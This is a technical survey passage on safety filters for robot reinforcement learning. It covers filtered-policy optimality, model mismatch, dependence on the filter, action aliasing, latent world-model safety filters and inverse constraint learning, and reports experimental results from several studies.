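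The theorem assumes that such a filter exists, that the safe set is not empty and that every training episode starts inside it. The robot's dynamics, the reward and the filter must stay the same over time, and the reward must be bounded and discounted.

1. The robot starts in the safe set, and every filtered action keeps it there, so it never fails, even early in training when the policy is poor.
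2. The task with the filter included is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with fixed rules and bounded rewards. An algorithm that provably converges on such problems therefore converges on this one, if its usual conditions on exploration and step size still hold.
3. Let φ(s, a) be the action the filter returns when the policy requests a in state s. The best achievable value V satisfies V(s) = maxₐ [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′)], where r is the reward, γ the discount factor and E the average over possible next states s′. The filter returns only safe actions, and the policy can obtain any safe action by requesting it. The maximum over all requests therefore equals the maximum over all safe actions, which gives the equation for the best safe policy. Because γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the two best values are equal.
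4. The policy and filter together earn exactly as much in the real task as the policy earns in the filtered one. A policy within ε of the best filtered value is therefore within ε of the best safe policy.

The third step depends on the filter blocking only unsafe actions. If it also blocks some safe ones, as the barrier with α = 1 does, the policy can only become the best policy that the filter permits.

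The theorem also does not cover how a safe policy compares with an unsafe one. Tan and colleagues' quadrotor had a lower task cost when it flew through the pillars than when it went round them, and no filter can recover that difference. The theorem is useful only where disturbances have a known limit. If the normally distributed pushes from the cliff-edge section acted on the robot, a push of any size would be possible, so no action would count as safe and the safe set would be empty.

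### Tests on a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested their result with a simulated two-wheel-drive car from Safety Gymnasium, a set of standard tasks. In one task, the car drives to a goal past four pillars. In the other, it circles as fast as possible inside a square wall. They trained a fallback policy and a network that estimates how safe each state is, and built two filters from them. The first filter uses the network's estimate, and the second simulates the fallback policy for up to 100 steps and checks that the car comes to a stop. Both enforce a clearance of only 2 cm.

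They compared these filters with constrained policy optimization and with ordinary reinforcement learning that ended each episode at the first violation. Over five training runs per task, the simulation-based filter allowed no violations, while the network-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. On the goal task, both filtered policies achieved about the same return as ordinary reinforcement learning, and constrained policy optimization reached that level only after much longer training. On the circle task, the policy with the simulation-based filter learned faster and ended with a higher return than the others.

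The theorem shows only that a filtered policy can match the best safe one, so it does not predict the higher return. The other policies could in principle have reached the same return. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept the car from wasting time on unsafe driving, which is common in this task because the reward favours speed close to a wall.

The fallback policy and its network, however, took 2 million steps of training, compared with budgets of 100,000 and 150,000 steps for the driving policies. The violation counts cover only the driving policies' training. A designer can train the filter once and reuse it for any task with the same vehicle and hazards. The simulation-based filter also had an advantage that a real car would lack, because its predictions came from the same simulator in which the car was driving.

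### When the filter has the wrong model

*FAITH* (2026) reports an experiment much like the braking robot. An object moves along a line, can change its speed by at most 1 unit per second, and must stay within 1 unit of the centre. It is rewarded for moving towards points 2 units from the centre, so safety and reward conflict. Zhang, Singh and colleagues trained policies through several filters. The returns in the table are negative, and values nearer zero are better.

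| Filter | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier that accounts for the braking limit | −219.40 | 100% |
| FAITH's learned filter | −220.64 | 100% |
| Barrier that ignores the braking limit, α = 0.5 | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Barrier that ignores the braking limit, α = 3 | −187.46 | 0% |

The first filter comes within 0.03 points of the calculated optimum, as the theorem predicts for a nearly perfect filter. The two barriers in the lower half of the table use a model in which speed can change instantly. At the centre, α = 0.5 limits the object to a speed of 0.5, although it could stop in time from a speed of 1.41. With α = 3, the barrier allows a speed of 3, from which the object needs 4.5 units to stop. This filter has the best return in the table because it lets the object leave the safe region.

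FAITH's filter learns from simulated experience, so nobody has to specify a braking limit. One network estimates the worst violation that will follow an action, and another learns to make the smallest correction that keeps this estimate acceptable. But training the filter requires a weight that balances small corrections against safety. At half the chosen weight, 99.99% of runs were still safe, but at a quarter, almost none were. Constrained training tries to remove the difficulty of choosing such a weight for the policy, but FAITH's designers still face it when training the filter.

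Even the best model cannot help when the robot has no safe action left. The theorem does not apply in that case, and ordinary action projection has no solution. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid that had to keep out of an area representing a person while something pushed it. The robot stayed out of the area in 21.5% of runs without a filter and 85.5% with FAITH, partly by giving up its balance and falling away from the person. A barrier filter on the robot's walking speed achieved 84.5%, so FAITH was only one percentage point better, and its return was about 30% lower.

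Real machines have errors that no simulator includes. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) designed a predictive filter for a small Crazyflie drone and measured how far the drone's movement differed from the filter's model. The largest error was 0.02 in simulation and 0.127 on the real drone. Because the real measurements included a significant number of outliers, they designed the filter for errors only up to 0.052, the average plus three standard deviations. This makes the filter less cautious, but its guarantee does not cover larger errors.

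### Taking the filter away

A policy that trains behind a working filter never experiences a collision, so it has little reason to learn the margin that an unfiltered policy might learn from collisions. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran an early and unusually large test of this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 policies, some with one of four types of filter and some without a filter, then tested each policy with the filter on and off.

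One task was to keep a pendulum upright. In another, a spacecraft started 100 to 150 m from a second craft and had to come within 20 m of it at no more than 0.2 m/s. The filter lowered the spacecraft's speed limit as it approached, much like the barrier in the wall example, from 0.41 m/s at 100 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m. Because 0.24 m/s is slightly above the 0.2 m/s allowed for docking, the filter alone did not ensure success. The table gives results for policies trained with a backup filter and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm from the quadrotor section. Some of these policies received a small reward penalty each time the filter intervened.

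| Task | Penalty for triggering the filter | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | None | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | None | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | 0.001 per step | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | None | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | 0.001 per step | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that policies sometimes come to depend on the filter. Whether this happens varies with the random seed, and a penalty makes it less likely. Policies trained with backup filters that have a predefined safe set depended on the filter least. The researchers think this is because these filters step in only at the last moment, which leaves the policy more room to explore than a barrier that corrects it earlier. For a policy that would eventually fly without a filter, training without one but with a penalty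 for violations was consistently among the best choices.

They left the size of the penalty for later work, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues examined it two years later. Their simulated drone had to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so tracking it perfectly would break the limits. Their penalty was a weight times the squared size of the filter's correction. The highest possible return was 250, and the returns below exclude penalties.

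| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a weight of 1, the policy performed best with the filter but failed almost completely without it. With a weight of 10, removing the filter did not change the average return but made the results vary much more. No policy broke the safety limits in flight while the filter was on. Without it, every policy did, even the one with a weight of 10, though higher weights led to fewer violations.

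The table also shows that the policy trained with neither filter nor penalty lost about a tenth of its return when a filter was added after training. Training with the filter recovered some of that, but the best filtered policy beat the best unfiltered one by less than 2%, well within the variation between tests. The clearer benefit was during training, where violations fell from at least 67% of steps to 0.2%, though each simulated training step took about five times as long. In real flights, the policy trained with the filter and a weight of 1 scored 316 out of 375, compared with 312 for one trained with a penalty for violations and 264 for the one trained with neither.

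If training penalizes a policy for the filter's corrections, the filter's rule becomes part of the reward. Any margin the policy still keeps without the filter therefore comes from an explicit training criterion.

### Part of the policy or part of the environment

A filter teaches a policy little because it turns different requests into the same action. In the wall example, requests for 1, 2 and 5 m/s all become 0.7 m/s and earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) and compare its effect on two ways of training with a filter.

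In the first version, the filter is part of the environment. The learning algorithm records the request for 2 m/s and the reward that followed, but nothing about the correction. In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy. The algorithm records the corrected 0.7 m/s and calculates how changing the request would have changed that speed. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both versions have the same best achievable return.

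The filter's placement can still change what the policy learns. If the filter is in the environment, the critic, which estimates the value of each action, should find requests for 1, 2 and 5 m/s equally good, because the filter reduces them all to 0.7 m/s. The policy then gets no signal to lower its request. If the filter is in the policy, the corrected speed is the smaller of the request and 0.7 m/s, so its derivative with respect to the request is zero for any request above 0.7 m/s, and the policy again gets no signal. But a real critic is never exact, and its errors often leave a slight slope that the policy can follow. The zero derivative is always exact, so aliasing, in which different requests produce the same action, is more harmful when the filter is in the policy.

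The difference depends on the learning algorithm. For one common family, whose policies sample actions from a probability distribution and whose critics estimate the value of states rather than individual actions, Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two versions make identical updates at every step. For TD3, whose policy outputs a single action, they tested both versions on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and the heating of a building. Results were similar on the pendulum, but on the other three tasks the version with the filter in the environment did clearly better, because some training runs of the other version never converged.

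Penalizing the correction restores the missing signal. With a weight of 1, a request for 2 m/s is 1.3 m/s too high and incurs a penalty of 1.69 points, while a request for 1 m/s incurs only 0.09, so the policy scores higher by requesting a lower speed. For a filter inside the policy, the designer can add a similar term to the policy's training objective or train a second critic to predict future corrections. With the better of the two remedies, the version with the filter in the policy matched or beat the penalized environment version on all four tasks, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. Treating the filter as part of the environment is therefore the simpler starting point, and it leaves the learning algorithm unchanged.

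In principle, a penalty on corrections does not change the best safe policy, because that policy never chooses an unsafe action and so is never corrected. But a policy that still explores at random will sometimes choose an unsafe action near the limit. It can avoid those penalties by staying further away, as SARSA does at the cliff edge. This may explain why the penalty slightly reduced the performance of the algorithm with random actions on the navigation task, where the shortest route passes close to obstacles.

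### Adding a filter to a finished policy

Engineers often want to add a filter to an existing policy. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with having the filter from the start. In its simulated game, two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 m field, and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

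Wu and colleagues trained a filter against an opponent that tried to force the robot into failure, then trained their own policy, S2C, behind that filter. For comparison, they trained four types of policy without the filter and tested each with and without it added afterwards. They did five training runs of each policy and had all the policies play one another.

| Training | Wins as trained | Wins with filter added | Safe games as trained | Safe games with filter added |
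|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 84.2% | 87.6% |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8% | 53.5% | 75.9% | 89.2% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 37.6% | 40.5% | 65.3% | 84.3% |
| Lagrangian constraint | 37.2% | 44.6% | 69.1% | 91.5% |

S2C won 76.5% of its games and was safe in 90.0%. Adding the filter made two of the other policies about as safe, but none came close to S2C's win rate. Wu and colleagues explain that the filter often interrupted these policies because they kept proposing unsafe actions. In a second version of the game, where one robot attacks and the other defends, adding a filter could do more harm. The policy trained with episodes that end at a violation won 68.1% of its games without the filter and 46.0% with it, and its share of safe games did not improve.

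The study also extends the theorem to games between two players. If both have perfect filters and neither can do better by changing its strategy in the filtered game, then neither can do better by switching to any other safe strategy in the original game. This follows because a perfect filter passes every safe action, so a better safe strategy would already have been available in the filtered game. The learned filter is far from perfect, since S2C still broke a safety rule in one game in ten.

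Against a human opponent, a real robot running S2C scored in seven of ten attacks and defended successfully in seven of ten. The best alternative succeeded in five attacks and six defences. These are small samples. Safety figures can again mislead here, since the policy from constrained policy optimization had no violations in defence but never got close enough to the human to stop an attack.

An added filter can work well when the policy was trained to accept what the filter changes. Zhang and colleagues trained a humanoid to walk at a commanded speed and direction, with no safety term. It kept out of protected areas in 80.4% of 4,096 simulated walks. They then added a barrier filter that changed only this command. With α = 1, safe walks rose to 99.7%, and the return fell by less than 3%. This probably worked so well because the policy still received an ordinary command, only slower or in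 another direction. FAITH corrects the joint movements instead and trains the policy through the filter. It had about two unsafe walks in 4,096, compared with about twelve for the added barrier, at nearly the same return.

Directly correcting a robot's movements can reduce performance if the policy wasn't trained through the filter. When Zhang and colleagues removed this part of FAITH's training in a car task similar to Oh and colleagues' circle task, the return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 and the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 98.4%.

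The same considerations apply to general-purpose robot models, such as the vision-language-action models in the previous section. They are good candidates for a filter because they are expensive to retrain and the filter only needs the movement they propose. But they usually output a movement of the arm or hand, not a high-level command that another trained policy carries out. If the filter pushes the arm sideways to avoid a vase, the model may receive camera images unlike any in its demonstrations, and small errors can then compound as they do for a car trained by copying. The filter also has to treat the vase as an obstacle and the cup as something to touch, although both are objects in the same image. A fair test should therefore measure how often the model completes its task without a collision, with and without the filter, as well as its collision rate.

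### What every filter needs

All of these filters need the hazard's position, or sensor readings that reveal it, and some model of how the robot moves. The model can be a formula (as in the wall example), a simulator (as in a backup filter), or a network trained on simulated experience (as in FAITH). If someone fits weaker brakes or loads the robot with a heavy parcel, the model is wrong until an engineer updates it. No filter could have protected Hao's robot arm, because its controller never received the pillars' positions.

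Position was easy to obtain in many of the real-world tests. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tracked their drone with motion capture, and Wu and colleagues attached trackers to both the robot and its human opponent. Zhang and colleagues' real humanoid used its own laser scanner, which updated 10 times a second, while the controller acted 50 times a second. A person walking at 1.4 m/s moves 14 cm between two scans. The hardware trials were demonstrations without collision statistics, so they do not show how much this delay matters.

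If the sensor overestimates the distance to an obstacle, the clearance shrinks by the same amount. In the wall example, a reading that is 20 cm too high lets the robot approach to within 10 cm of the wall instead of 30 cm. If the error exceeds 30 cm, the robot can hit the wall even though the filter applies its rule correctly at every step. An engineer who knows the largest likely error can add it to the required distance, but this keeps the robot further away than necessary when the sensor is accurate.

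## Hazards that nobody can write down as a distance

The filter in the wall example enforced a distance of 0.3 m. When a robot lifts an open bag of sweets, no such distance separates a safe lift from a spill, because the gripper has to touch the bag either way. The outcome depends on how the bag bends and how the sweets slide inside it. Engineers have no practical formula for that, but anyone can recognize a spill in a photograph, and a filter can learn from those judgements.

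### From labelled images to a filter

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter built from a world model, a classifier and a value function. The world model is a network that predicts what will follow from an action, using a compressed description of the camera images called the latent state z. The classifier learns from human-labelled images to give each latent state a score ℓ(z), which is negative if a failure is visible and positive otherwise.

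The value function extends the classifier's judgement into the future:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)},

where z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a. V(z) is therefore the lowest score the robot will pass through if it acts as safely as it can from now on. If V(z) is negative, the robot can no longer avoid failure.

Suppose the robot has just yanked the bag upwards by its closed end. Nothing has fallen out yet, so the classifier gives a score of 0.8. But every available action now leads to a spill, which scores −1, so V is min(0.8, −1) = −1. A moment earlier, V was positive because the robot could still have lowered the bag to the table.

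At run time, the filter calculates V for the state that the proposed action would lead to. If V is at or below a threshold, a fallback policy trained to keep V high takes over. Reinforcement learning estimates V and trains the fallback policy using only the world model's predictions, so this stage causes no real spills, although the world model must be trained on recordings of them.

Nakamura and colleagues checked the method on a simulated car with a round obstacle, where the correct answer is known. They tested the fallback policy from 250 starting states in which the car could still avoid the obstacle. It succeeded from 240 of them when it worked from images and from 246 when it received the car's true position.

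### Toppling blocks and spilled sweets

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip. The classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. The table compares the latent safety filter with SQRL, which estimates the risk of a violation and intervenes when the risk exceeds a chosen limit. Each row covers 50 runs.

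| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving SQRL's risk limit prevented only three more failures in 50 runs, but left the robot unable to finish most of them.

In the hardware test, a Franka arm picked up an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of lifts that spilled sweets. When a person steered the arm, the filter blocked a sharp pull on the closed end of the bag and slowed side-to-side swings, but did not interfere when the person lifted the bag by its open end.

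Nakamura and colleagues then tested the filter with two policies trained by imitation. They deliberately made one unsafe by sealing the bag during its demonstrations, so the demonstrator could lift it by the closed end without spilling. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single Skittle, whereas the unfiltered policy often emptied about 85% of the bag. The other policy, trained on careful lifts, spilled one Skittle in 15 lifts both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. The hardware test included no competing filter.

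The same filter also prevented spills when the Skittles bag was green or purple and when a black cloth covered the table. It failed with Classic and Peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder recognized the new bags as similar objects, but that the world model had no data on how they move.

### Predictions that are too optimistic

A world model can predict a safe outcome for a dangerous action that is missing from its training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on recordings in which a car never entered a certain hazardous area. When they used it to predict a drive into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe spot elsewhere. A value function based on such predictions rates the drive as safe.

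Their filter, UNISafe, treats unfamiliarity as a hazard. It uses five extra networks for the robot arm and ten for the car, all trained on the same recordings from different random starting parameters. Each predicts the next latent state as a normal distribution. The networks tend to agree where recordings are plentiful and disagree where they are scarce. UNISafe measures the disagreement as

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each distribution),

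where H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Suppose two networks predict a block's position with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If their predictions are identical, u is 0. It is still 0 if both have a standard deviation of 4 cm, because they agree about how random the outcome is. If the standard deviation is 1 cm but the predictions are 4 cm apart, u is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks. The measure therefore responds to missing knowledge and not to ordinary randomness.

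The filter treats a situation as unfamiliar when disagreement exceeds a limit ε. For a robot playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues set aside 30 recordings and found the level of disagreement that 90% of each recording's steps stayed below. They set ε to the 28th smallest of these 30 values. If a new recording comes from the same source, there is at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of its steps fall within the limit. This guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't limit how many unfamiliar situations the filter misses.

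The new score is the smaller of ℓ(z) and κ(ε − u), where κ is a positive constant, so it turns negative when u exceeds ε. Because V is calculated from this score, the filter also avoids states from which the robot would be forced into unfamiliar ones. If even the fallback action is too unfamiliar, the robot can halt and wait for a person.

In the Jenga test, the researchers replayed 50 recordings in which the tower had collapsed. It collapsed again in 82% of replays with the original latent filter and 8% with UNISafe. Because every recording was a failure, the test does not show how often UNISafe would obstruct a good player. A simulated task, in which the arm pulls the middle block from a stack of three, gives a better idea of how much UNISafe hinders the task. Over 1,000 starts, failures fell from 41% without a filter to 30% with the original and 20% with UNISafe, while the share of runs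 that timed out rose from 1% to 8%. A filter trained only on successful runs, with unfamiliarity as its only hazard, still failed in 28% of runs.

More data can replace the added caution. Seo and colleagues trained the car's filters on 1,000 careful drives plus a varying number of random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. With 50 random drives, the original filter classified 84% of states correctly and UNISafe 93%, with safe and unsafe states weighted equally. With 500 or more, both reached 97%.

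### When all the predictors are wrong together

Networks can agree and still be wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) drove a simulated car onto a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's networks still agreed on a wrong prediction, and the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later. It uses the recent errors to set the radius of a ball around the next predicted state, then takes the lowest V within the ball. When the model predicts well, the ball is small and the filter rarely intervenes. On the slippery patch the errors grew, the ball expanded, and the filter steered the car away in time.

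They also tested the filter on a real arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, in 480 runs that replayed recorded throws. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, about two thirds of a second, their filter rescued twice as many failed throws as the best of three others. UNISafe did well when the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, a movement unlike those in training. In a separate simulation with altered timing, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled the robot. The weakness of Cao and Bansal's filter is that it can react only after a prediction has gone wrong.

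Sometimes the model is adequate but the outcome depends on something no camera shows. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, describe a robot sliding a fried egg off a spatula, where the amount of oil can determine whether the egg slides or flips. Their filter rates an action by its worst plausible outcome. It excludes unfamiliar predicted states, because otherwise it could reject a safe action over a physically impossible outcome. They report that the filter reduced failures on a Franka arm from 44% to 13%.

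### What the compressed image leaves out

A filter can't react to a hazard that the world model drops when it compresses the image. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a ball in a simulated maze and a block that the camera could see. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so the same push was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The world model gave both scenes of each pair almost the same latent state. Its filter treated the two scenes alike in every pair, blocking the push in 484 pairs and allowing it in the other 116.

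The researchers compared three ways of using the safety labels. They set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of all hazardous actions.

| Use of the safety labels | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the finished world model | 15% | 30% | 39% |
| Train the world model on them as well | 12% | 32% | 32% |
| Train a separate image encoder on them alone | 3% | 16% | 72% |

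All three filters came close to the 2% target on average, but the first accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block and offset this by being stricter about the walls. With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter, but it touched a wall in 6% of runs, compared with at most 1% for the other two filters and 37% without a filter.

Nakamura and colleagues' Skittles filter also used a classifier trained on a finished world model. It may lose less information, because its images pass through a separately trained, general-purpose vision model. Mootz and colleagues tested only one maze and one world model, so their percentages may not apply to other robots.

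### Inferring a rule from a detour

Labels require someone to say what a failure looks like. Inverse constraint learning instead uses people's behavior to infer what is forbidden. Suppose people cross an empty hall between two doors. The straight route is 10 m long and crosses floor tiles A, B and C, but everyone passes to the left of them and walks 12 m. If they want to walk as little as possible, something on the straight route must be forbidden.

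*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a training loop that alternates between two steps. One trains a policy to maximize a known reward within the current constraint. The other adjusts the constraint to mark states that the policy visits and the people don't. In the hall, the policy at first walks straight across, so the constraint marks A, B and C. The policy then has to go round. If it passes on the right, the constraint marks that side as well, even if people go left only out of habit.

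Many other rules would explain the same detour. Perhaps only B has a wet patch, and people keep half a metre away from the patch. The learned constraint then covers both the hazard and the people's margin, and nothing shows where the hazard ends and the margin begins. Or perhaps nothing is forbidden, and people dislike those tiles enough to walk an extra 2 m.

More varied demonstrations can narrow this down. Someone who steps on A to reach a side door shows that A is allowed. If people still go round A when that adds 20 m, a dislike of A would have to be strong enough to outweigh 20 m of extra walking, though no number of detours can prove a strict ban. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses start and goal positions so that new demonstrations will reduce the uncertainty most. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*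 (2026) deals with a similar ambiguity about how objects can move by letting the robot explore through touch, which is a poor way to investigate a suspected hazard.

The inference also depends on people acting efficiently. If they wander, every route they don't take looks forbidden. According to Nakamura and colleagues, some later methods don't need to know the reward, but they still need demonstrations that are at least locally optimal for some task.

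Robots can use inferred constraints in new settings. *ILCL* (2025) learns rules about the order and timing of events from demonstrations of a peg being pushed into a shallow hole. A real Panda arm trained with those rules then inserted the peg into unseen holes tilted at 90, 60 and −25 degrees. This task requires almost the opposite of clearance, because the peg has to stay in steady contact with the hole. The trials show that transfer is possible but don't measure how reliable it is. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) applies the idea to collision avoidance with a quadcopter and a swimming robot, and needs no recordings of failures.

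### Whether a learned rule is explicit

The latent filters check an explicit condition at every step, so their margin is not implicit in the way the robot arm's or the racing drones' margins are. People also specified the hazard by labelling images of spills. But nobody chose how early the robot has to stop pulling on the bag. That timing comes from the world model's predictions and can be wrong for a stiffer bag, much as a learned clearance can be wrong for a wider pillar. Inverse constraint learning infers even the hazard, so a filter can end up strictly enforcing a person's unstated habit.

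An engineer can make a latent filter more cautious by raising its threshold, but a threshold of 0.3 for the Skittles bag does not correspond to any number of centimetres or seconds. Raising the threshold helps only if V is roughly right. In the Jenga replays, Seo and colleagues gave the original filter a threshold of 0.2, four times UNISafe's 0.05, and the tower still fell 82% of the time.
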